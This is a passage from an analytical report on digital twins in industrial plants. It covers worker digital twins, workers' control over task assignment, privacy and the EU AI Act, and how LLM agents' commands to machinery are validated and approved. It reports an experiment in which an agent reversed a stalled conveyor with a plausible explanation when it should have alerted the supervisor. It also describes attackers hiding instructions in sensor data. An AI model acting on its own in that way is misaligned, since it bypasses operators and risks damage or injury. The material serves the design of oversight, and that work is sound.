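
Soman, Farghaly and colleagues (2025), in *Digital twin construction with a focus on human twin interfaces*, followed much the same cycle on a building site in central London, although they call their method design science research. The site was next to a major railway station, and the project had more than 20 subcontractors. Their managers met weekly to plan the coming weeks' work and wrote the plans on whiteboards.

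The researchers sat silently through nine of these meetings and interviewed eight future users of a new control room. They identified 16 requirements and classed 12 as essential, such as showing each subcontractor's three-week plan and linking every activity to its deliveries. Some requirements came from the researchers because the users had not known such functions were possible. After workshops with the users, the team installed three large touchscreens and kept modifying the system during about five months of use. The twin collected and analysed data, but people carried out every action, so it was closer to a digital shadow.

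The screens coloured each planned task according to a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score depends on a delay factor *D* and a penalty *P*. *D* is the expected delay divided by the days left until the task starts. *P* is for unmet conditions, such as missing documents or two trades booked into the same zone, and is 0 for none, 0.5 for one and 1.5 for more than two. The published formula is 1/(1 + e^(−(3 − *D* + *P*))).

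As printed, the formula gives a task with no delay and no problems a score of 0.95, and a task with one problem a higher score of 0.97. This is presumably a misprint, since a minus sign before *P* would make the second score 0.92, which fits the explanation in the text. The definition also omits the case of exactly two problems. Soman and colleagues do not report whether low scores predicted actual delays, and a manager shown a reassuring colour would have no way to check.

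The project teams reported that the information manager saved five hours a week and that the board's weekly update took 10 minutes instead of 45. They could deal with twenty work packages in one 45-minute meeting, which had previously taken eight hours over four sessions. These figures come from workshops with the teams and the platform's provider, without statistical analysis, and the researchers did not evaluate how usable the interface was. The researchers conclude that decisions became more accurate as well as faster, but their evidence is mostly about speed.

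The study's interviewees were managers, planners, digital engineers and subcontractors. Its list of what different users might want to see includes "worker performance" for the site manager, but the labourers whose performance would be shown are not among the users listed. A twin can therefore go through the whole cycle of human-centred design and still leave out some of the people it affects.

### How MAS4AI assigns a shared task

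The European project MAS4AI includes workers among the agents. *The MAS4AI framework for human-centered agile and smart manufacturing* (Sidorenko, Motsch and colleagues, 2023) describes how a worker and a robot could share an assembly task that requires more dexterity than the robot has.

Each worker has a record in the same AAS format as the machines and agents. It lists the worker's role, qualifications, capabilities and skills, and the devices the system can use to reach them, such as augmented-reality glasses. The researchers also planned models of the worker's productivity, attention, memory, personality traits, motivation and stress tolerance, but some of these models were not yet in the record when they published the paper.

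When the worker logs in, the system fills in the record, which passively describes the worker, and starts an agent that deals with other agents on the worker's behalf. Sidorenko and colleagues call this agent a "Human Digital Holon", a holon being an agent that can contain other agents.

The product being assembled also has an agent, which looks up the next production step and the capabilities it requires. This agent then finds resources through the contract-net protocol, an established bidding procedure in which it announces the task, suitable agents make offers, and it chooses among them. The worker's agent checks the record to see whether the worker is able and free to do the job. If its offer is accepted, it adds the task to the worker's agenda.

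The system then combines the worker's and the robot's actions into a behaviour tree, a branching plan that determines which action comes next and under what condition. The worker receives instructions, for example through the glasses. A camera follows the worker's hands, and the plan moves on when it detects that an action is complete.

In the detergent plant, the tank 1 agent might announce that the stirrer needs a new bearing. The technician's agent finds the right training in the record and a free hour at two o'clock, makes an offer and is assigned the job, which the technician then sees in the agenda. He may know things that are not in the record, such as that the last delivery of bearings was faulty or that his shoulder hurts too much to lift the motor.

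Sidorenko and colleagues describe no step at which the worker accepts, declines or exchanges a task. A worker could presumably leave a task undone, but then the camera would never detect a completed action and the plan would stall. They also leave open how to interrupt a running task reliably.

Workers have more influence over how the task proceeds. The researchers write that a worker can coordinate the assembly while the robot helps by reacting to commands. They propose letting the system lead when, for example, a novice does not know the next step or the robot cannot predict the worker's movements well enough to help safely. The glasses could also show the whole behaviour tree, so the worker would know what the robot was about to do.

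A right of refusal would not be hard to add. The worker's agent could hold back its offer until the worker accepts the task, which is prior approval with the worker as the approver. If waiting for an answer would slow the bidding too much, the worker could set limits in advance, such as no heavy lifting this week. Without either option, the agents assign the work, and whoever designed the bidding and filled in the records controls the assignment.

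### Letting workers choose from a list

*AI-Assisted Integrative Workforce and Capacity Management* (Perevalova, Oette and Findeisen, 2025) starts from a factory where assembly workers already assign themselves to jobs on a physical planning board. The board has little space, goes out of date and cannot check whether a worker's safety training has expired. The paper proposes a digital dashboard on which workers would still choose their own jobs.

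A worker signs in at a shared screen with a badge or QR code and sees a ranked list of orders. The software has already removed orders the worker cannot do because a machine is down, material is missing, a qualification has expired or the job involves an adhesive the worker cannot tolerate. The worker picks an order to start immediately or up to a week ahead. An optimiser then checks the choice against working-time rules, machine capacity, due dates and other constraints. If there is a conflict, the worker sees the reason and some alternatives, and can raise it with a team lead.

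This reverses the roles in prior approval, so the worker makes a proposal and the software checks it. The worker still has much more say than in MAS4AI.

| | MAS4AI | Scheduling dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the task | Agents, through bidding | The worker, from a filtered list |
| How the worker can decline | No step described | By choosing another order |
| Who can overrule the worker | Not applicable | The optimiser, with appeal to a team lead |
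| Who sets the criteria | The designers of the agents and records | Planners, who set priorities and limits |

Workers can choose only from the orders left in the list. If a clerk forgets to record a renewed certificate, an order that requires it disappears, and the worker may not know that anything is wrong. Perevalova and colleagues plan to add explanations, in the worker's own language, of why an order is or is not available. They will introduce them only if a pilot succeeds and the works council, which represents the employees, approves.

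The ranking could also steer choices towards the company's goals, since the optimiser's objectives include high throughput and small deviations from the plan. The dashboard also divides orders into parts as long as a shift, whereas workers chose two-hour tasks on the old board. If workers now choose once a shift instead of about four times, they have less control over their day, even though the procedure looks the same.

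### What a human digital twin measures and changes

A worker's training record changes a few times a year, but a human digital twin also follows the worker during the shift. Krupas, Kajati and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Human-Centric Digital Twin for Human–Machine Collaboration*, report a proposal to build such a twin from a worker's capabilities, patterns of behaviour and a wellness index. They point out that a machine can send data about itself, while data about a person has to reach the twin through sensors or software. The idea is still a small part of the field. In 422 papers on digital twins and people, "human digital twin" appeared as a keyword 17 times, compared with 229 for "digital twin".

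*A Human Digital-Twin-Based Framework Driving Human Centricity towards Industry 5.0* (Modoni and Sacco, 2023) describes the data flows in more detail. Sensors supply the worker's position and posture, and possibly measures of stress and fatigue. The worker's twin combines these with the worker's skills and a model of how the worker behaves and thinks. A machine's twin can read the worker's twin and adapt the machine to that person. In the pilot design, augmented reality warns workers about nearby heat, ultraviolet radiation or noise and shows them personalised instructions.

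Fatigue is much harder to measure than location. A camera can locate a worker fairly directly, but software has to infer fatigue from signs such as posture or movement. If a technician walks slowly because of a sore knee, the software might classify them as tired, and a machine could then adapt to fatigue that isn't there.

*A Human-in-the-Loop Digital Twin Architecture* (Christopher and Sajeev, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, avoids this problem by modelling only the body's position and movement. It describes a system for a drone assembly station in a university laboratory. Several cameras locate 17 points on the worker's body, mostly joints, 20 times a second, and the worker doesn't have to wear sensors. Software sends the coordinates to a simulation, where they move a jointed human figure.

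The simulation calculates the distance between the figure's pelvis and a conveyor. The conveyor normally runs at 70% speed. It slows to 50% when the worker enters a warning zone and stops if the worker comes closer. It also stops if the right hand touches a restricted area, and a supervisor has to restart it once the area is clear. A worker in the warning zone who thinks the slowdown is unnecessary can restore the normal speed by raising the right hand above the shoulder for three seconds, although someone reaching for a high shelf might make the same gesture by accident.

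Participants walked, turned, bent and approached the conveyor. The system processed the expected 20 updates a second, with a delay of about 100 milliseconds, and every safety response followed in less than 50 milliseconds. If these delays add together, a person walking at 1.5 metres a second covers about 22 centimetres before the conveyor reacts. Filtering reduced the jitter of the figure's pelvis from about 2.5 centimetres to less than half a centimetre.

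The abstract states that the system met or exceeded all its performance targets, but connection stability reached only 85%, against a target of 95%. Christopher and Sajeev attribute this to the laboratory's network. The software tracks only the first worker it detects and looks for another only after that worker has been missing for more than 30 frames, or about a second and a half. Until then, the conveyor would not slow down for a colleague who approached it. The thesis describes no contact check for the left hand.

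These responses took place in the simulated production environment, so the tests do not show that the system can protect anybody from a real conveyor. A plant would still need a safety controller that works independently of the cameras and the network.

### How far workers have tested these systems

Of the systems described so far, only the London control room was clearly evaluated by people using it in their own jobs. They were mainly managers and planners, and no agent assigned them work.

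MAS4AI's demonstrators were laboratory prototypes. When Sidorenko and colleagues published their paper, the project was setting up pilot lines in the automotive, wood, bicycle, bearing and metal industries and had not yet done its final evaluation. Modoni and Sacco carried out a pilot study and were assessing their framework in other industrial fields.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has not closed this gap. Perevalova and colleagues write that their dashboard significantly reduces coordination work, but give no measurements. Christopher and Sajeev tested their system with "multiple participants", whom they do not describe as production workers, and collected comments from industry experts. There is some evidence that software can track a body or match a person to a task, but hardly any on whether workers would trust such a system, correct it or feel able to refuse the tasks it assigns.

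### Protection and surveillance

*Towards Smart Manufacturing Metaverse via Digital Twinning in Extended Reality* (2025) proposes monitoring workers' fatigue in real time and identifying changes in their physical, cognitive and emotional health, to make the workplace safer and better for them. This is a reasonable hope, because a system that detects a technician's exhaustion could postpone a dangerous repair, and one that records allergies can keep a worker away from an adhesive that could trigger a reaction.

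The same paper also proposes using these models to optimise workers' performance. A fatigue reading that prompts a break can also help a manager compare how quickly people tire. Under MAS4AI's design, the system would lower a tired worker's recorded capabilities. This could protect the worker from an accident, but it could also lead agents to offer the better jobs to someone else. If pay or future shifts depend on those jobs, workers have a good reason to hide their fatigue.

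Krupas and colleagues write that new technology should not interfere with workers' rights to privacy, autonomy and dignity. Critics can object that these designs treat people as equipment to be scheduled. MAS4AI does this almost literally, listing a worker, a production module and a transport vehicle as examples of production resources. The designers could answer that a common format is merely convenient, and that shift rosters have always treated people as capacity. But workers can argue with the supervisor who wrote the roster, and they lose that opportunity when an agent bids on their behalf, unless the designers provide a substitute.

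One reply to these worries is data minimisation, which means collecting only what the purpose requires. The safety rules in the Chalmers system use 5 of the 17 points: the two hips, to locate the pelvis, and the right shoulder, elbow and hand. The other 12 serve mainly to make the figure move realistically. A system built only to stop a conveyor could discard them, and would not need the worker's name.

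Data minimisation helps less with assigning tasks, because the software has to know who is qualified. A loosely worded purpose for collecting data can also undermine minimisation. Perevalova and colleagues limit data collection to safety, auditability and process improvement, but process improvement could easily include finding out who works slowly. Removing names is not a complete solution either. Lam, van Moorsel and Pourmirza (2026) warn in *Trustworthiness in Digital Twin Systems* that linking data from several systems can re-identify people in anonymised records.

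Another reply is to process the data locally. MAS4AI's planned camera runs its detection software on a small computer at the workstation, so a plant could keep the video there and send only a signal that the worker has finished an action. This would reduce the risk of leaks and stop managers from watching the footage. But anyone who stores the signals with their times, including the employer, can still work out how long each worker takes over each step.

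Consultation can cover the purpose of monitoring. Workers could agree to a fatigue alarm on condition that no supervisor sees individual readings and that the system deletes them after each shift. A works council with a right of refusal can insist on such terms. German works councils, for example, have a say in the introduction of technical devices that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If management only asks for comments, it can ignore them. Even a strong council may accept a system that some of its members dislike.

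Companies should also ask workers directly what they want, because models of them can misjudge their preferences. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared people's stated workplace preferences with those predicted by their digital twins, which were models for predicting survey answers rather than sensor-fed models of workers. The twins overestimated how much people valued most attributes, including collaboration and transparent leadership, and underestimated their interest in career development. A company that relied on such models might offer its staff more transparency when they wanted career development.

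Consultation seems the most useful of the three replies, because data minimisation and local processing both depend on somebody deciding what the data are for. It works best combined with the other two, since a promise not to look at individual readings is easier to believe if the system never stores them.

### Data protection and the ban on emotion recognition

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers data about any identifiable worker. A moving skeleton without a face can count as such data if a badge reading or the shift plan reveals whose it is. The employer needs a legal basis and a specific purpose, and may collect only the data necessary for that purpose. Health data, which include an intolerance to adhesives and probably a fatigue score, need an additional justification. Consent is usually a weak basis at work, because employees may fear the consequences of refusing.

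Perevalova and colleagues say their approach aligns with the GDPR, and they restrict access by role. They also want to show information on hall monitors, where a message that an order is blocked because of an intolerance could disclose a worker's health problem to everyone nearby. Sidorenko and colleagues acknowledge that privacy matters for their records but do not examine it.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited the use of AI to infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines apply this ban to inferences from biometric data, such as facial expressions, voice, body movements or heart rate. Physical states such as pain and fatigue do not count as emotions. Under the guidelines, the exception is narrow and does not cover general monitoring of stress levels as a safety measure.

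| What a system might infer | Likely position under the ban |
|---|---|
| Distance from a conveyor | Outside it |
| Fatigue | Outside it, as a physical state |
| General stress levels, from body sensors | Probably prohibited |
| Changes in emotional health, from biometric data | Probably prohibited |
| Motivation, from a questionnaire | Outside it, because the data are not biometric |

Several of the more ambitious plans for human digital twins therefore face legal problems in the EU. MAS4AI's personality model includes the worker's emotional state, which a company could not lawfully infer from camera footage for general planning. A questionnaire would avoid the ban, but the GDPR would still apply, and workers might not answer honestly if agents used the results to assign jobs.

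The AI Act also classifies systems as high-risk if they assign tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, or monitor and evaluate workers' performance. MAS4AI's full set of worker models would probably qualify. The dashboard is harder to classify, because checking whether a certificate is valid differs from judging a person's character. Once the relevant duties apply, employers will have to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system, but this does not give workers the right to refuse it.

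The ban on emotion recognition may be hard to enforce because it depends on what the software infers, not on what the camera records. A system that interprets a slumped posture as fatigue falls outside the ban, while one that interprets it as sadness falls within it. A worker in front of the camera cannot tell which inference the software is making, so somebody independent of the supplier would need to inspect what the software calculates and where it sends the result.

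## How an agent's action is checked before it reaches the machine

Under supervision, an agent's command takes effect before any person has accepted it. The operating company can still add an action check, which automatically tests the proposed action against rules or a simulation before it reaches the machine. Such a check can keep up with the agents, but it detects only the kinds of error it was designed to detect. As with preset limits, much of the oversight therefore lies with whoever writes the rules and chooses which actions need a person's approval.

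### From proposal to execution

At 10:00 the tank 1 agent in the detergent plant reads in the twin that the stirrer is vibrating while turning at 120 revolutions a minute. It proposes slowing the stirrer to 80. In a plant with action checks, the agent submits this change as a request, because it cannot send the command to the motor itself. The request names the equipment, the new speed, the reason and an expiry time.

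Software first checks the form of the request. The command must exist, the speed must be in the unit the motor's drive expects, and the agent must have permission to change this stirrer. Mistakes at this level are mundane, and Xia's examples are a task too vague to break into steps (such as optimising a factory's efficiency), an alarm e-mail that no program can send, and a conveyor that is offline when the command to start it arrives.

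The software then checks the request against the process engineer's limits. The stirrer must not drop below 70 revolutions, so 80 passes. Next, the software runs the twin's model of the tank for the two hours the batch still needs. Suppose the simulation predicts that slower stirring will spread the heat less evenly, so that the liquid near the steam coil reaches 67 °C, above the 65 °C limit. The safety controller would not step in, because it acts only at 80 °C. The software returns the request with the reason, and the agent tries 95 revolutions, which keeps the simulated temperature at 64 °C.

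The new plan would delay a customer's order by twenty minutes, and the company requires prior approval for such delays. The operator approves the plan at 10:12. The software then repeats the tests, because conditions in the tank have changed in the meantime, and passes the command to the PLC. Afterwards it compares the measured speed with the requested one.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
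|---|---|---|
| Form | A command that does not exist, a wrong unit | A well-formed command that does harm |
| Rules | A value outside the limits | A harmful value inside them |
| Simulation | Harmful effects later in the process | Effects the model leaves out |
| Prior approval | Problems known to the operator but absent from the data | Anything the company has not reserved for approval |

Vyas and Mercangöz, researchers at Imperial College London, propose operator, validator and reprompter agents that are meant to recover from errors in a chemical plant without human intervention. Returning a failed request to the agent can correct a slip, but each new attempt is also another chance for a bad proposal to get through. If a check misses 2% of bad proposals and an agent makes ten independent bad ones in a row, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Sending the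 request to a human operator after three failures would keep this below 6%.

### Xia's three layers

In Xia's design, the physical layer contains the machines and their conventional controllers, and the LLM layer contains the agents. The digital twin layer lies between them and passes data up to the agents and commands down to the machines. Each module of the plant has its own twin and agent, so a transport module, for example, has a transport agent.

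In the version for continuous control, a program called the Data Observer uses fixed rules to turn raw signals into short messages. For example, a changed bit in a controller might become the message that a workpiece has reached a certain holder. Each agent subscribes to the messages relevant to its role and generates a command, which is the only step that depends on the language model. Another program, the Command Handler, then reads the command and calls the matching service.

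As described, the Command Handler interprets commands and connects them to services but does not judge their effects. It would be a good place to check actions, since every command passes through it. Xia leaves automated verification to future work and suggests combining simulation with formal checks on commands and plans. In the laboratory experiments, the main protection against a bad command was continuous human supervision.

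Xia's 2023 planning experiment used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model older than GPT-4. A user typed a task in ordinary language. A manager agent divided it into steps for the modules, and operator agents turned each step into calls to individual components. Of 50 tasks, 88% led to a plan that ran on the laboratory plant and achieved its purpose. The small number of tasks makes the 95% confidence interval wide, from about 76% to 94%.

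Xia first reported the control experiment in September 2024, in *Control Industrial Automation System with Large Language Model Agents*. Five models each had to produce the right command in 100 situations, some routine and others exceptions such as a missing part or a failed sensor. Xia then trained the models further on events paired with the correct commands, and tested them again. The percentages are the share of commands that matched the reference answer.

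| Model | Routine, before training | Exceptions, before training | Routine, after training | Exceptions, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 41% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-70B | 87% | 50% | 94% | 97% |
| Llama-3-8B | 53% | 3% | 99% | 91% |
| Qwen2-7B | 63% | 69% | 97% | 97% |
| Mistral | 34% | 19% | 61% | 9% |

All of these models are now several generations old, so the figures don't show how often a current model would fail. Separating routine cases from exceptions is still worth copying, because GPT-4o's overall score of 81% doesn't show that it made no mistakes in routine operation and failed in most of the exceptions. The published percentages imply 68 routine cases and 32 exceptions, of which GPT-4o got 13 right. If a check had caught nine out of ten of its wrong commands, a wrong command would still have reached the plant in about two of the 32 exceptions.

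In one of the failures, a conveyor did not move forward, and the agent should have alerted the supervisor. Instead, it ordered the conveyor to run in reverse, explaining that this might clear a jam. A test of form would have let the command through, because it was well formed and the conveyor could carry it out. To block it, the check would need a rule that nothing may restart a conveyor after a failed movement until a person has looked at it.

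The explanation also sounded reasonable, and human raters gave it 3 out of 5. Across all the exceptions, GPT-4o's explanations averaged 4.0, although most of its commands were wrong. An operator who judges a request by its explanation could easily approve a bad request.

GPT-4o had no failures in 32 exceptions after training, but its failure rate in similar cases could still be as high as about 9%, and exceptions in a real plant may not be similar. Xia warns that training changes a model's behaviour for all inputs, so it is desirable only if engineers know well enough what inputs to expect. Mistral became better at routine work after training but worse at exceptions.

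### Checking the data before the agent acts

A faulty sensor can mislead an action check as well as an agent or an operator. *AgenticTwin* (Hasan, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026) uses the twin to find false readings. The twin predicts each sensor's reading from earlier readings, the time of day, the season and known physical relations. The software subtracts this prediction from the actual reading to get the residual. If the twin predicts 60 °C in tank 1 and the sensor reports 52 °C, the residual is −8 °C. A classifier uses the reading, the prediction and the residual to decide whether there is a fault and what kind.

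Four LLM agents then help the operator understand the event. The diagnosis agent suggests a cause, the retrieval agent looks for similar past cases and the mitigation agent recommends a remedy. The supervisor agent combines their outputs into one answer. The system only gives advice, so a person must take any action.

Hasan and colleagues tested it on 34,991 readings of temperature, dew point and humidity, which a weather station in Jena, Germany, took every ten minutes. They added four types of artificial fault: sudden spikes, slow drift, a sensor stuck at one value and replayed old data. The best classifier found 95% of the faults when only one could occur at a time and 90% when several could overlap, with almost no false alarms. These are good results for a small system with three closely related variables, but a production plant has many more sensors, and its normal state changes whenever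 operators change the product.

To test the agents, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 12,000 operator questions with reference answers. They scored 15 language models by how closely their answers matched the references in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. Giving the models a small knowledge base of fault types raised the average score for recommended remedies from 0.66 to 0.84, and the smallest models gained most. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, reached 0.96.

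Three specialised agents also did better than one large model that received all the information and tasks in a single prompt. They scored 0.92 for remedies, against 0.78 for the best single model, which had almost four times as many parameters as the three agents' models combined. The size of this advantage is uncertain because the model behind the diagnosis agent scored 0.93 in this comparison but 0.84 in the earlier test with the knowledge base, and the paper does not explain the rise.

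Similarity of meaning is a weak measure for anything that might reach a machine. "Lower the set point to 55 °C" and "lower the set point to 35 °C" are nearly the same sentence, but the second would ruin the batch. The scores therefore show how well the agents reproduce an expected explanation, but provide little evidence of whether their remedies are safe. The residual is more useful for checking actions, because the software can use it to identify a reading that may be wrong before an agent acts on it.

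### What the Industrial AI Agent Manifesto demands

Xia's and Hasan's systems leave the final judgement to people. *The Industrial AI Agent Manifesto* (van Schalkwyk and Whiteley, 2026), a proposal from the Digital Twin Consortium, describes how agents could act with less human involvement. It sets out ten "laws" for agents in safety-critical plants, though these have no legal force. The consortium has over 200 members from industry, universities and government, but notes that the opinions are the authors' own. Van Schalkwyk, the lead author, works for the software vendor XMPro.

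The manifesto reports no test of a system built to these laws. In a shorter companion article, *Digital Twin Consortium Framework for Trustworthy AI Agent Deployment*, van Schalkwyk and Whiteley write that digital twins already do this work in production, but they give no results and list procedures for testing compliance among the next phases.

The manifesto's central demand is to separate deciding from acting. Agents may observe, plan and request, but they cannot directly control a motor or valve. A validation layer tests each request, and the plant's control systems determine what happens. Explicit rules that an auditor can read override an AI model's output. These rules must include equipment limits and physical laws such as the conservation of mass, and any request that breaks them must fail. For example, a plan to draw 12 tonnes from a tank that holds 10 would fail regardless of the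 agent's reasoning.

This is sound engineering, and it also offers some protection against manipulation. The manifesto describes an attacker who hides instructions in sensor data or operating logs, and relies on validation to reject the resulting commands. Validation would stop a command to run the stirrer at 300 revolutions, but not one to run it at 70, which is within the limits and might still spoil the batch.

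Some of the manifesto's claims go further than its mechanisms support. Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley write that an agent "physically cannot recommend prohibited actions". An LLM agent can generate practically any text, including a prohibited request, but a validation layer can refuse to carry it out. They also promise that safety is structurally guaranteed. The structure can guarantee that every executed request meets the written rules, but this ensures safety only if the rules are complete and the data are correct.

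The manifesto sorts operating conditions into zones. In the green zone, agents act on their own. In the yellow zone, they act under supervision and notify a person. In the red zone, they must hand the matter to a person within a set time. Outside the safe operating range, conventional safety systems take over, and the manifesto separately requires emergency stops and fallbacks. However, its deployment plan describes the yellow zone as having a "human-in-loop", which usually means that a person approves an action before the agent takes it. Before using the scheme, a company would have to decide whether the yellow zone requires approval or only supervision.

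Companies are supposed to grant autonomy gradually, starting with monitoring, then advice, then coordinating maintenance, and finally closed-loop control. Before an installation goes into service, the agents must run continuously for at least 15 days. If they ran for those 360 hours without a failure, the calculation used for the Jülich test would put the upper bound on their failure rate at about one per 120 hours. This is better than the Jülich bound of one per 30 hours, but a modest basis for autonomy in a safety-critical plant.

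The manifesto measures success partly by whether operators accept more than 60% of the recommendations and, in the last stage, by whether people intervene less than 5% of the time. A system could meet both targets because its agents are reliable or because its operators have stopped looking for mistakes. A better measure would be the number of errors that get past both the checks and the people.

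### Determinism when an LLM proposes the action

Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley demand that identical operating states lead to identical validated actions. The manifesto applies this determinism to validation and execution but lets the agent's reasoning vary, so it allows LLM agents even though they can respond differently to the same prompt.

The check can be deterministic. If its rules are fixed and its simulation contains no uncontrolled randomness, it gives the same verdict every time it receives the same plant state and proposed action. But the proposed action comes from the language model. With the plant in an identical state, the tank 1 agent might propose 95 revolutions in one run and 100 in another. Both might pass, and the stirrer would then turn at different speeds even though each verdict was reproducible. This meets the manifesto's narrower requirement but not its headline requirement.

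A company could try to make the agent repeatable by fixing the model version, the prompt and the settings that introduce randomness. Xia considers repeatability achievable in theory, but notes that unpredictable disturbances in the input can still change the outcome. A real plant rarely returns to the same state, and a vibration reading that differs in the last decimal place may produce a different proposal.

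Alternatively, the validation layer could choose the action. The agent would suggest slowing the stirrer, and a conventional optimiser would calculate the speed from the state and the limits. The system would then come much closer to taking the same action whenever the state is the same, though the outcome could still vary if the agent sometimes made no suggestion. It would also lose some of the flexibility that led the company to choose an LLM agent. This seems worthwhile for numerical settings such as speeds and temperatures, but not for open-ended tasks such as reorganising production after a breakdown.

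Storing the proposal, the state and the version of the rules is enough for reviewing an incident, because an engineer can then repeat the check without making the agent produce the same proposal again. A repeatable check can still be wrong. If whoever wrote the rules typed 7 instead of 70 as the minimum speed, the software will approve the same harmful request every time.

### Who writes the approval list

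A request that has passed its tests may also go to a person, depending on a list that somebody drew up earlier. One example is the Factory Operations Blueprint, the chip company NVIDIA's reference design for an agent that manages a factory by coordinating more specialised agents. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reported its announcement in June. In a November technical post, NVIDIA (2026) says that developers connect their data and tools, configure the agents and "define which decisions require operator review".

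The post describes a production line for circuit boards. After a camera system reports a defect, one agent inspects the board again, another arranges for a robot to take it to rework, and a third investigates the cause and writes a report recommending a correction. A developer could require review before the robot moves the board, before anyone adopts the correction, at both points or at neither. Operators at two factories with the same agents could therefore have very different amounts of control.

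In the detergent plant, the developer might require approval for the command "change delivery date". If the tank 1 agent then slowed the stirrer, the batch could finish late and miss its lorry, delaying the delivery without any agent using that command. A list based on consequences could cover this case, for example by requiring approval for any action that delays a delivery by more than fifteen minutes in the simulation, though its reliability would depend on the simulation's accuracy.

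NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* describes a stricter arrangement for agents that do office and software work, in which a human must approve every action that changes the state of a system. In a factory, operators would have to approve every small correction to a stirrer, but the arrangement would still be a sensible starting point for new agents. The company could exempt one type of action at a time, once it had evidence that the checks caught the relevant errors, and record who agreed to each exemption.

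The manifesto covers authority more carefully than NVIDIA's post does. It requires the operations manager, the safety manager and the plant manager to approve any increase in autonomy. A process engineer and an operations supervisor can approve minor changes to the rules, and the designers of an agent may not approve it for production. An AI engineer and the operations manager must approve even a change to an agent's prompt template. The manifesto's table of approvals omits the operator on shift, who has to deal with whatever the agents may now do without approval. Adding an experienced operator to the group would take little effort, and that person might notice risky actions that seem harmless to people in an office.

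### Two acceptable requests that conflict

Suppose the detergent plant adds an electric booster heater to each tank, and one power cable, or feeder, supplies both heaters and much of the other equipment. The feeder can carry 500 kW and currently carries 350. The agents for tank 1 and tank 2 each request another 100 kW at almost the same time. The software adds each request separately to the current load, gets 450 kW each time and approves both. The load rises to 550 kW. A circuit breaker should protect the cable, but if it trips, both tanks and everything else on the feeder lose power.

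The fault lies in the delay between checking a request and seeing its effect in the data. The second check ran during that delay, so it still used a load of 350 kW. Each calculation was correct, and neither agent misbehaved.

The software can close the gap by reserving the requested power when it approves a request and holding it until the heater's consumption appears in the measured load. The capacity left for other requests is then the limit minus both the measured load and the reserved power.

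| Request | Measured load | Already reserved | Capacity left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank 1, 100 kW | 350 kW | 0 kW | 150 kW | Approved, 100 kW reserved |
| Tank 2, 100 kW | 350 kW | 100 kW | 50 kW | Refused for now |

The check and the reservation must be a single step that no other request can interrupt. Otherwise, both agents could find 150 kW free before either had reserved any. Once the heater is running and the meter shows 450 kW, the software must cancel the reservation, or it would count the same 100 kW twice. The reservation needs an expiry time in case the agent fails before it switches the heater on. The software also needs to leave a margin for equipment the agents do not control. With tank 1's heater on, plugging in a 60 kW vehicle charger would raise the load to 510 kW.

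Another solution is joint checking, in which the software collects requests for, say, five seconds and tests them together. Here 350 + 100 + 100 kW exceeds 500 kW, so the software can look for the best combination, such as heating tank 2 first because its order is due earlier, or giving each tank 75 kW. Reservation would favour whichever request arrived first. Joint checking adds a short delay and needs a rule for setting priorities, which the company must again decide.

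Reservation is simpler and suits quantities that software can add up, such as power, steam or storage space. Joint checking can also handle conflicts that do not involve a shared quantity. If the tank 1 agent proposes to send a batch to tank 2 while the tank 2 agent proposes to start cleaning, no total exceeds a limit, but simulating both actions together would show cleaning fluid in the product.

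The manifesto requires conflict detection with automated resolution, and that safety always take priority over optimisation, but it does not describe a method. The priority rule would not help with the heaters, because both requests serve production. Prior approval might not help either, because each request has a predicted load of 450 kW and looks fine if the operator sees it alone. The approval screen needs to show the other waiting requests and what the software has already reserved.

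How engineers divide work among agents also affects how often conflicts arise. Nogueira and Skogestad (2026), in *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, suggest dividing and bounding LLM agents' tasks by the principles control engineers use to break a plant into parts. In the detergent plant, an engineer could put a single controller in charge of the feeder and have both agents request power from it. The arrangement would still fail if any agent or person drew power without a request, or if agents called each other directly and bypassed the check, as DLR's shadow pattern permits.

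### Inaccurate twins, stale data and missing rules

A harmful action can pass a simulation if the model is wrong. In one of Xia's studies, LLM agents adjusted the settings of a simulated mixing process. Xia warns that the agents may choose plausible but physically invalid settings if the simulation omits or distorts something important, and that the results need testing in the real process. In the detergent plant, engineers may have calibrated the model with a thin liquid, but the tank now holds a thicker one that mixes poorly at 95 revolutions.

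If the agent and the check use the same twin, they share its errors, so it helps to have a separate program run a simple calculation as well. The company can also tighten the limit to allow for the model's known error. If predicted temperatures are usually within 2 °C of the measured ones, the check should reject any action predicted to heat the liquid above 63 °C, to keep it below 65 °C. Large differences between predicted and measured values, like those in AgenticTwin, are a warning that either the model or a sensor is wrong, and it makes sense to suspend the agents' autonomy until someone finds out which.

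Even an accurate twin can mislead when its data are out of date. Suppose the tank 1 agent wants to move a batch that would take up half of tank 2. The twin shows tank 2 as 40% full, so the batch should bring it to 90%. But the reading is ten minutes old and tank 2 has been filling at 2% a minute, so it is now 60% full and would overflow. To prevent this, the software can give each reading a maximum age, equal to the remaining margin divided by the fastest plausible rate of change. Here the margin is 10% and the rate is 2% a minute, so the check should refuse any reading older than five minutes. A reading can easily pass that age while a request waits for an operator's approval, so the software has to repeat the check before execution.

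A stuck sensor keeps sending the same value with a new timestamp, and replayed data can also carry current timestamps, so checking the timestamp may not reveal either fault. The classifier in *AgenticTwin* checked for both kinds of fault but missed about one fault in ten when several could overlap.

Missing rules are the hardest of these problems to solve, because engineers will struggle to write rules for the unforeseen situations in which Xia favours LLM agents. The checks are therefore likely to be weakest where the agents are most useful. However, many rules do not depend on the situation. The liquid must stay below 65 °C whatever causes the disturbance, and the feeder cannot carry more than 500 kW on any day. Rules about permitted outcomes cover far more situations than rules about how to respond to particular events, provided the simulation can predict the outcome.

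The software can also refuse every type of action that nobody has explicitly allowed. This would stop an agent from opening a drain valve that the engineers had forgotten to mention. It would not have stopped the agent in Xia's experiment from reversing the conveyor if reversing was normally allowed, because only the circumstances made that action wrong.

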